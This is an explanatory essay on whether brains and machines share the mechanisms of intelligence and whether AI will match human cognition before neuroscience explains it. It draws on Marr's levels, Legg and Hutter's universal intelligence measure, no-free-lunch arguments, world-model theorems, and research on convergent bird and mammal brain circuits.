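# Whether intelligence works the same way in brains and machines, and whether machines will have it before humans understand their own

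## The argument and the terms it depends on

Neuroscientists try to work out how brains think, while artificial intelligence (AI) researchers choose a task, such as translating a sentence or proving a theorem, and try to build a machine that performs it. The two fields have exchanged ideas since the 1940s, but researchers in both still disagree about how far they are studying the same thing and which field will reach its goal first.

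One answer to both disagreements combines two claims. The universality claim is that intelligent systems arrive at the same mechanisms, whether evolution or engineers produced them, because the tasks, the world and the nature of computation allow few alternatives. The order claim is that machines will match human cognition before humans can explain their own. "Mechanism" here means the algorithm and internal states by which a system turns inputs into behaviour, so two programs that always give the same answers can have different mechanisms.

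In premises, the argument runs:

1. The mechanisms of intelligence are not peculiar to brains.
2. People can find a working mechanism by search or training without being able to explain it.
3. Search and training get there faster than the analysis of brains does.

Therefore machines will do what human thinking does before anyone can explain how people do it.

Premise 1 is neither sufficient nor necessary for the conclusion. Nuclear fission shows why it is not sufficient. Fission follows the same physics in a reactor as in the ground, where a uranium deposit at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, sustained a natural chain reaction about two billion years ago. But physicists still had to discover fission and work out how neutrons keep it going before they could build the first reactor, in 1942. Intelligence could be similar. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist, thinks it is. In an essay published by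 the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that physics guarantees that some program could do whatever a brain does, but that nobody will write it without progress in philosophy first.

The synthesis of urea shows why premise 1 is not required. Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, from a simple salt in 1828. The liver makes it by a different route, a cycle of enzyme reactions that Hans Krebs and Kurt Henseleit did not work out until 1932. Engineers could likewise match human thinking before anyone can explain it, using a mechanism that no brain has used. The order claim would then be true even though the universality claim was false. In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, the MIT computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio (2021) expected machines to differ from people in roughly this way. He wrote that there are probably infinitely many forms of intelligence,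 and that engineers are unlikely to hit on the human one without knowing the constraints under which it evolved.

Premise 1 can also be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the weaker claim that brains consist of parts and that people can in principle build computers that do the same things. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, go further and propose that natural and artificial intelligence probably share their basic principles, or at least have closely connected ones. Even shared principles would not imply shared mechanisms, since birds and aeroplanes obey the same aerodynamics but only birds flap their wings.

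### Marr's three levels of explanation

The usual tool for separating these readings comes from the British neuroscientist David Marr. In his posthumous book *Vision*, Marr (1982) proposed that fully understanding an information-processing machine requires understanding it at three levels.

The top level covers what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. Shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the items makes no difference, that paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and that returning an item cancels its price. Marr points out that these conditions define addition, so a cash register ought to add, whatever is inside it. The middle level covers how the machine represents the numbers and which steps it follows. The bottom level is the physical parts.

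To add 37 and 25 on paper, a child adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 62. On an abacus, each rod of beads stands for a column. The user adds 5 to the 7 on the units rod and, because the total passes ten, clears ten beads and pushes up one on the tens rod. This is the same algorithm, since both methods use decimal columns and a carry. A chip holds the two numbers in binary, as 100101 and 011001, and produces 111110. The simplest adding circuits still pass the carry from column to column. Faster ones work out the carries for many columns at once, which hardly anyone would try on paper. A chip of that kind solves the same problem as the child and gets the same answer, but the way it does so is almost entirely different.

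Marr described the levels as only loosely coupled, though hardware makes some algorithms more attractive than others. He noted that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wires grow one by one in three dimensions. In the computers of his day, connections were about as numerous as logic gates, and the flat wiring favoured doing things in sequence. An earlier paper by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, argued that the problem determines the computation, the available hardware shapes the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. If that is right, brains and machines that face the same problem should agree most at the level of computation and least at the level of hardware. They may or may not agree at the level of algorithms, which is the level the universality claim is about.

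Poggio, who helped create the scheme, later wrote that he does not believe its levels strictly apply to the brain, which scientists have to study at all levels at once. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, objects that Marr's bottom level lumps together a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions it serves in an organism, and the organism's coupling to its environment. The boundary between algorithm and physical parts is also hard to draw in living tissue. An artificial network represents the strength of each connection with one number. According to Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018), a single connection in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, contains a chemical network of hundreds of kinds of molecules. Researchers do not yet know whether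 that chemistry is part of the brain's algorithm or only part of the machinery that runs it, and the answer affects how similar brains and artificial networks are.

### Four grades of universality

For sorting claims, though, the levels work well enough. They yield four grades of universality, from weak to strong:

1. Any computer could run it. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory could compute whatever a brain computes.
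2. Intelligent systems solve the same problems, such as recovering the shape of an object from an image.
3. Intelligent systems use the same algorithms and representations to solve them. (A representation is the pattern of internal activity that stands for an input.)
4. Intelligent systems consist of the same physical parts.

Many people who work on AI accept the weakest grade, but little follows from it. Marr used a version of it to answer the objection that brains work in parallel and computers in series. He argued that a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one, so the difference is no reason to think a computer couldn't perform the same tasks. This doesn't show whether the computer would perform them in the same way. The strongest grade is false of current AI systems, because they run on silicon, and no version of the argument needs it.

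Two intelligent systems don't necessarily face the same problems. Marr described the housefly, whose vision controls its flight through about five independent, very fast systems. One lands the fly whenever its visual field expands quickly enough. He thought it extremely unlikely that a fly represents surfaces at all, and inconceivable that all seeing animals use the same representations, because they use sight for such different purposes. The universality claim can therefore be, at most, that systems would converge if they faced similar tasks in a similar world.

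The third grade is the universality claim proper, and good performance is weak evidence for it. Marr and Poggio learned this from their work on stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images. They devised an algorithm for it, but measurements of human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use it. A second algorithm for the same problem fitted human perception better.

The first algorithm could be identified by how it failed, because different procedures tend to fail in different ways under strain. The same method works on machines. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels to language models, the networks behind chatbots, and reports both a difference from people and a similarity. When researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30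 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. People who can count don't fail this way. Yet GPT-4's judgements of probability broke the rules of probability theory in much the same pattern as human judgements do. This similarity suggests that the model and people may share a process, but a model trained on human writing could have picked up the pattern from the text without sharing the process that produces it in people.

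A more direct check is to look inside both systems. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model of the brain should pass two tests. Its behaviour should match, and its internal representations should differ from a brain's by no more than one individual's differ from another's. This is a demanding standard for the third grade, but experimenters can measure it.

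### Solving cognition and understanding it

The order claim compares solving cognition with understanding it. Solving cognition means building a system that can do the tasks humans do by thinking, whether or not anyone can explain how it does them. Understanding cognition means explaining which computations produce human thinking, why they work and how the brain carries them out. Marr complained that early AI researchers confused the two by treating a program that performed a task as a theory of the task.

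On this definition, understanding intelligence requires explaining it at all three of Marr's levels, which makes the claim that machines will have intelligence before humans understand their own easier to satisfy. Someone content with the top two levels might say neuroscience has succeeded long before someone who wants every circuit explained. Some of the disagreement about which field will succeed first is therefore about how much neuroscience has to explain.

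Premise 2 can seem odd, since a programmer normally has to know the steps of a procedure in order to write them down. Training removes that requirement. An artificial neural network is a program of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function to other units. The weights usually start out random. During training the computer runs the network on an example, measures the error *E* between the output and the desired output, and shifts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

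new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has one weight, 0.5, and multiplies its input by that weight. For an input of 2, the network gives 1, but the desired output is 3. If *E* is half the squared difference and η is 0.1, the rule raises the weight to 0.9 and the output to 1.8. Repeating the step brings the output closer to 3. Large networks do this for billions of weights, using a method called backpropagation to calculate all the rates efficiently.

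The designers choose the arrangement of the units, the examples and the measure of error. For a language model, the error is mainly how badly it predicts the next word or piece of a word. The designers do not choose the final weights, which determine the algorithm the network runs. Ku and colleagues observe that computer scientists have in this way created systems they do not understand. Poggio and Gabrieli compare this situation to that of electricity between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when people could make useful devices but had no full theory of them. So premise 2 is already true of many tasks, and the dispute is over whether it extends to everything human thinking does.

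### Where the argument came from

Both parts have roots in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical units that either fire or stay silent, and showed how networks of them could carry out logical operations. If that is what brains do, materials other than living tissue could do it too.

The idea of training without explanation appears in Turing (1950). Turing guessed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write that much. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a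 new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and that the mechanism would be easy to program.

Turing compared this to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement takes the place of natural selection. He expected the process to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness does not have to wait for a random improvement. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the pupil. He admitted that his evidence was thin. He had taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

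Turing's proposal contains almost all of premise 2 but not premise 3. He compared educating a machine with programming it by hand and with evolution, but did not ask whether education would outpace the study of brains. Later researchers did. Poggio reported in 2021 that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, had raised from 10% to about 50% his estimate of the chance that engineers would win "the race for intelligence" without help from neuroscience. The order claim does not require engineers to do without that help, since they could borrow a good deal from neuroscience and still finish before neuroscientists have explained the brain.

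### Who accepts which claim

Deutsch's view is one of four that show the range of opinion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, stated his in the title of a post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors set out a research programme that starts from the brain. They expect a better understanding of neural computation to bring about the next revolution in AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to establish backpropagation in the 1980s, has argued since 2023 that it may be a better way of learning than the brain's.

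| | Universality claim | Order claim |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes | Accepts it for the brain's useful algorithms, not for its circuits | Accepts it, if understanding means explaining every circuit |
| David Deutsch | Accepts the weakest grade: a computer could run a mind | Rejects it: the theory has to come first |
| Zador and colleagues | Accept that brains hold ingredients machines can use | Doubt it: they expect brain research to lead the way |
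| Geoffrey Hinton | Doubts it where learning is concerned | Leans towards it |

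## What mathematics proves about universal intelligence

If the tasks, the world and the nature of computation allow few ways to be intelligent, it might be possible to prove this without studying brains. Several theorems together largely settle what a computer could run in principle and show that a capable agent must have certain information about its surroundings. But none of them shows that two intelligent systems must use the same algorithm, which the universality claim requires.

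### What a computer can run

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. He showed that a single machine of this kind can compute anything the others can. Its tape holds a description of another machine's rules and that machine's input, and it carries out those rules step by step. Ordinary computers do the same when they run programs, except that their memory is limited.

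Turing's proof covers procedures that someone could write down as rules, so it covers brains only if such rules can describe what brains do. In 1985 David Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram separately proposed that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. If they are right, a computer could simulate a brain, because a brain is a physical system. Wolfram's version assumes that a physical system holds a finite density of information and transmits it at a finite rate. Deutsch's universal computer was a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can simulate one given enough time.

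The principle is a conjecture about the laws of nature, and nobody has proved it or found a physical process that breaks it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) deny that intelligent machines follow from it. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model humans can produce will ever capture, partly because people live in open-ended environments where past averages are an unreliable guide. This is mainly an objection to the idea that engineers could obtain the right program. Landgrebe and Smith could be right even if the principle is true, because it gives no method for finding that program and no limit on how long it would take to run. But evolution produced brains that cope with such environments without anyone modelling them first, so search could still find a working system even if a model is too hard to write.

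All this supports only the weakest grade of universality, that a computer could run whatever a brain runs. Since a computer can run every algorithm, this gives no reason to expect it to use any particular one.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define intelligence without using people as the standard. They collected informal definitions by psychologists and other experts, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is:

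Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could work out and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
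- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen universal computer, the "reference machine".

One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one will be right half the time. If they are biased, an agent that tracks the results can do better by changing its guess.

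The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to reward the same preference for simplicity.

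IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. The formula does not depend on how an agent works inside, so two agents can have the same score and no mechanism in common. The measure therefore supports only the grade of universality at which intelligent systems solve the same problems, and only because it defines intelligence that way. Legg and Hutter do not prove that brains and machines have to face the same problems.

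The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, weights each one by its simplicity, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer can run it. To calculate K, a computer would have to find the shortest program with a given output, but a shorter candidate may run for years without finishing, and Turing proved that no general method can tell whether such a program will ever stop. Even a machine that knew K would have far too many possible futures to evaluate. The score can't be computed exactly either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) explains that a computer can only approach the score's true value in the limit, which makes it hard to turn the formula into a practical test.

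The choice of reference machine causes a more serious problem. Mathematicians can usually ignore this choice, because switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. In Legg and Hutter's formula, though, K is an exponent, so a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a reference machine that gives an enormous weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but the first time the agent deviates, its rewards stop forever. An AIXI that starts with these weights won't deviate unless it expects the policy to earn almost nothing, so it never learns that doing so wouldn't have stopped its rewards. When predicting a string of binary digits, such an AIXI can get stuck with a policy that is right a third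 of the time, although random guesses would be right half the time.

Leike and Hutter could push AIXI's score almost to the minimum by choosing a suitable machine, or raise the score of any computable policy almost to the maximum, even a policy of doing nothing. They regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Extra exploration reduces the damage, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), but it changes the agent. The score also still depends on the machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's aim of judging decisions across many environments but rejects their use of Occam's razor altogether. The mathematics therefore defines an ideal form of intelligence only after someone has decided which environments count as simple.

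### Why every learner needs preferences

The need for prior assumptions also appears in much simpler cases of learning from examples. Suppose three inputs, A, B and C, are each labeled yes or no. A learner sees that A's label is yes and has to predict the other two. Suppose also that the four possible combinations of labels for B and C are equally likely. The table gives the number of correct predictions for three learners.

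| True labels of B and C | Learner predicts yes, yes | Learner predicts no, no | Learner predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Every learner averages 50%, because each unseen label is yes in half of the possibilities and no in the other half. The learner that predicts the same label for B and C as for A does no better than the one that predicts the opposite. This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996. If all ways of labelling the unseen inputs are equally likely, no learning method does better on average than any other, or than guessing.

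The theorem rules out a universal learner on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that the real world is nothing like this. Almost all possible strings of data are patternless. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. But real data, such as photographs and sentences, are highly regular and compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks have inductive biases, built-in preferences for some explanations over others, that suit such data.

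Suppose instead that B and C are both yes with probability 1/2, and each of the other three cases has probability 1/6. The learner that predicts yes twice now scores 67% on average, and the one that predicts no twice scores 33%. The preference for uniform labels helps here only because the world tends to have them.

Learning as such favours no method, so any pressure on brains and machines to use the same mechanisms has to come from the world. Brains and networks that learn from the same orderly world both need biases that suit it, which is a reason to expect some resemblance between them. But several quite different sets of biases could suit that world well enough, so the resemblance isn't proven.

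### Agents with many goals need a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions an agent cannot be general without a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps sensing and acting can behave intelligently without any internal representation of its surroundings. If he was right, intelligent systems could differ in something as basic as whether they contain a world model.

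Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states, where some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other and the probabilities of what follows each action never change. The agent has at least two actions and sees the whole state. A goal is a state to reach, either on the next step or eventually, and goals can be combined into sequences and either-or choices. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal with up to *n* sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

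A world model here means an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine such an estimate for every action and state, with an error no greater than:

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a door has a 1/2 chance of opening when pushed. If an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible agent at goals with up to 101 sub-goals, an observer can work out that chance from its choices to within 0.1. With 10,001 sub-goals, the margin falls to 0.01. So even an unreliable agent needs an accurate model if its goals have enough sub-goals, although it can remain ignorant of rare events.

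Richens and colleagues proved this by asking what the agent would do when offered two incompatible goals. For example, the agent might have to choose between aiming for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 pushes and aiming for it to open more often. A competent agent aims for the likelier outcome. Someone who repeats the offer with 31, 32 and so on can estimate how often the door opens from the number at which the agent switches.

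They also tried the method on trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition on competence. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on meeting the condition exactly, at least in small artificial worlds.

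In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that only has to get its next step right needs no model. An agent that pursues many goals in one environment also doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but according to earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt, it does need to know this if it has to adapt to changes in the environment. How much two agents must have in common therefore depends on what they have to do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main theorem to settings with hidden information and randomness, which are closer to the conditions brains work in.

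The theorem improves on a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby's proof only requires the controller to respond in a fixed way to each state. A controller that did the same thing in every state could meet that requirement.

The theorem leaves open how an agent stores its model. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's choices, without looking at its internal activity, and they say they have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. A gigantic table that listed a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. So would a program that simulated the future before each move. An observer could extract the same probabilities from both, although their mechanisms differ. The theorem shows that intelligent systems that solve the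 same problems must also hold some of the same information, but it doesn't establish that they share algorithms or representations.

### Whether learning to think like a person is intractable

One published proof, if valid, would undermine premise 2, that people can find a working mechanism by training without being able to explain it. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the psychologist Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and their colleagues accept that cognition is computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but argue that nobody could find it by learning from data.

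In the thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She wants a program, no longer than some set length, that responds to situations as a person might. The program only has to choose a humanly possible response slightly more often than chance would, and her method only has to find such a program some of the time. Both the program's advantage over chance and the method's success rate may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too fast.

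Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this task is NP-hard. No known method solves NP-hard problems in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The argument starts from a problem already known to be hard: given examples with yes/no labels, decide whether some short program predicts every label or whether no short program does noticeably better than guessing. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method for her own task, she could run it on these examples and check whether the result beat chance. That would solve the hard problem quickly, so presumably she has no such method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys".

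Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the argument switches between two kinds of data. Dr Ingenia's task is to learn from human behaviour, but the proof needs a method that can learn from any source of examples a computer can sample quickly. That includes sources nobody could learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to hide its input. A class of problems can be hard as a whole even though many of its members are easy, and human behaviour is much more orderly than cryptographic output. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess.

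Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers cannot learn to label these photographs, which they have done well since 2012. It would even show that they cannot learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey.

People can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one, and someone might try to use this fact to repair the proof. Guerzhoy answers that human working memory is small, so people run such algorithms with pen and paper, and a record that included the written steps might be much easier to learn from. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for inductive biases that happen to suit human behaviour. His objection is convincing, because a proof that applies equally well to things computers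 already do cannot show that they are incapable of human-like behaviour. He adds that he hasn't proved the opposite either, so Premise 2 remains an empirical question.

### Whether human intelligence is general

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers disagreed in public about how these results apply to people. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had similarly called AGI a misnomer.

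Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no-free-lunch point that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he described both brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

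Hassabis is right that a person with unlimited time and paper could follow the rules of any Turing machine, but no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any program that predicts the next binary digit of a sequence, someone can write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite digit. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the first program gets every digit wrong, however long it learns. Nature probably contains few such sequences, so this hardly weakens Hassabis's claim in practice. But it does mean that his claim, like the reply of Goldblum and colleagues to no free lunch, depends on the world being orderly.

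LeCun's chess example has a limitation too. It shows that people are poor at one task, as we should expect of any finite learner, however general. The two men mostly disagree about how wide a range of tasks deserves the word "general", and no theorem can settle that. Hassabis was not claiming that machines were already general in the human sense. Fortune (2026) reported that he said at Davos the following month that AI systems were then "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Legg and Hutter's measure would in principle score people and machines on the same scale, but in 2007 they did not know where people would fall on it. They noted that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and that a person's score might not be very high compared with those of some machine-learning algorithms.

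## Whether separately evolved brains work alike

No theorem shows that intelligent systems must use the same algorithms, but they might still tend to. Separately evolved brains offer a way to test this. Birds, mammals, octopuses and insects descend from common ancestors with much simpler brains, and their lineages became intelligent after they separated. If two of these lineages independently evolved the same solution to a problem, there are probably few other good ones. A solution that both inherited is much weaker evidence, since evolution may have kept it only because another was hard to reach.

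### Telling convergence from inheritance

Biologists call a shared trait homologous if the species inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if it evolved separately. They can often tell which from the family tree. Bats fly but their closest relatives don't, and the common ancestor of bats and birds walked on four legs, so the two groups must have evolved wings separately.

Development can also help show whether similar organs evolved separately. Like a human eye, an octopus eye has a single lens that focuses an image on a retina. But the human retina grows out of the embryo's brain, while the octopus's grows from its skin. Nerve fibres run across the front of the human retina and create a blind spot where they pass through it. An octopus has no blind spot because the fibres leave from the back of its retina. These differences would be strange if both species had inherited a finished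 eye from a common ancestor.

The answer also depends on the trait, because two organs can be convergent even though many of their parts have a common origin. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but both kinds of wing are modified forelimbs, which the two groups inherited from a common ancestor. Octopuses and people both use the gene *Pax6* to start building an eye, and their common ancestor already had that gene.

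### Birds and mammals

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Both groups inherited its pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, but the two versions look different. In mammals, most of the pallium is neocortex, a sheet with six layers. Signals from the senses come through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and mainly reach the fourth layer. Cells there pass them to the layers above, which combine them, and cells in the fifth and sixth layers send the results to other parts of the brain. A bird's pallium consists mostly of dense clusters of cells. The largest group of clusters is the dorsal ventricular ridge, and another region, the hyperpallium, lies above it.

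Corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, show that birds can think well without a neocortex, which scientists once doubted. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues let scrub-jays wake up in two compartments, one where they got breakfast and one where they went hungry. When the jays later received pine nuts in the evening, they stored about three times as many in the compartment without breakfast. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues put food in a transparent tube open only at the ends, so animals had to go round to an opening instead of reaching straight for the food. Ravens did this on every trial, about as well as chimpanzees. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a chimpanzee's brain weighs around 400 grams, while corvid and parrot brains weigh at most 25 grams.

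These results don't prove that corvids have general intelligence. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* points out that many of their abilities could be adaptations to particular tasks. Scrub-jays hide food in the wild, for example, so their ability to plan well might be mostly limited to storing food.

In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that bird and mammal brains are more alike than they look. They used polarised light to work out the direction of individual nerve fibres in the pallium, and injected tracers to follow the connections. *Conscious birds* describes fibres in the sensory areas that run at right angles to one another, forming layers and columns, with the same small circuit repeated across them. In both groups, one set of cells receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them and a third sends them out of the pallium. But the researchers found this pattern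 only in the sensory areas, and much of what makes crows clever probably happens elsewhere, so intelligence does not require a cortex-like arrangement throughout the pallium.

The circuits also differ in ways that could affect what they compute. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that the combining cells in birds send more signals back to the input cells. The input cells of the dorsal ventricular ridge also connect directly to the striatum, a region that helps select movements. This may give sensory signals a shorter route to influencing a bird's choice of action.

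### Where the bird circuit came from

In the 1960s, the American neuroanatomist Harvey Karten noticed the similarity between the circuits. According to *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits*, he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the same circuit, which is arranged in clusters in birds and in layers in mammals. Many developmental biologists disagreed, because the two circuits grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium. In February 2025, *Science* published three papers that tested these views by examining the cells.

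In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared how the circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. They injected embryos at different stages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, and later checked where the marked cells ended up. The cells that receive signals from the thalamus form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but in the mouse they form after other cortical cells. The last cells to form in the mouse join the circuit as combining cells, while the last to form in the corresponding part of the chick's brain stay outside it. Geckos have two circuits, one of which forms in the mammalian order and the other in the order of the chick's ridge.

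Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately. Marco Grillo, a member of the team, compared them to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The family tree partly supports this, since nobody has described such a circuit in amphibians, and researchers failed to confirm an early report of one in fish.

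The conclusion relies on the assumption that an inherited circuit would still develop as it did in the common ancestor, but evolution sometimes changes how a structure develops without changing the structure itself. For example, fruit flies form their body segments almost all at once, while many beetles form them one after another, yet biologists regard the segments as homologous. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that their method can't rule out a common origin, but they consider it unlikely because they know of no homologous brain circuit whose development differs so much between species.

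The other two teams compared mature cells. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024), the preprint of the second *Science* paper, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues measured which genes were active in 91,829 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from lizards, turtles and mice. Nearly all types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen other neurons' activity, had a clear counterpart in the mouse. Excitatory neurons, which pass activity on, matched well in the hippocampus but had diverged in most other regions.

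In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained artificial neural networks to recognise a cell's type from the stretches of DNA that switch its genes on, with separate networks for humans, mice and chickens. When given chicken DNA, the networks trained on mammals correctly identified most broad types of cell. Inhibitory neurons again matched closely, and excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees.

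All three teams therefore agree that birds and mammals inherited their inhibitory neurons. They also all found that excitatory neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex resemble those in the mesopallium, a part of the bird's dorsal ventricular ridge. This resemblance is harder to interpret. In the preprint, Zaremba and colleagues called these cells homologous, but the published abstract of *Developmental origins* only describes their gene activity as similar. Some of the matching mouse cells send signals to the thalamus, while mesopallial cells mostly connect to other parts of the forebrain, so the resemblance doesn't fit Karten's theory neatly.

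Zaremba and colleagues also found convergence within a single brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium, which is part of the ridge, grow from different parts of the embryo. Their cells still differ shortly before hatching, but in adult chickens several cell types in the two regions are almost indistinguishable. The cells may have become alike because both regions process sensory signals. However, both regions also draw on the same genes, which makes convergence easier than it would be for two unrelated lineages.

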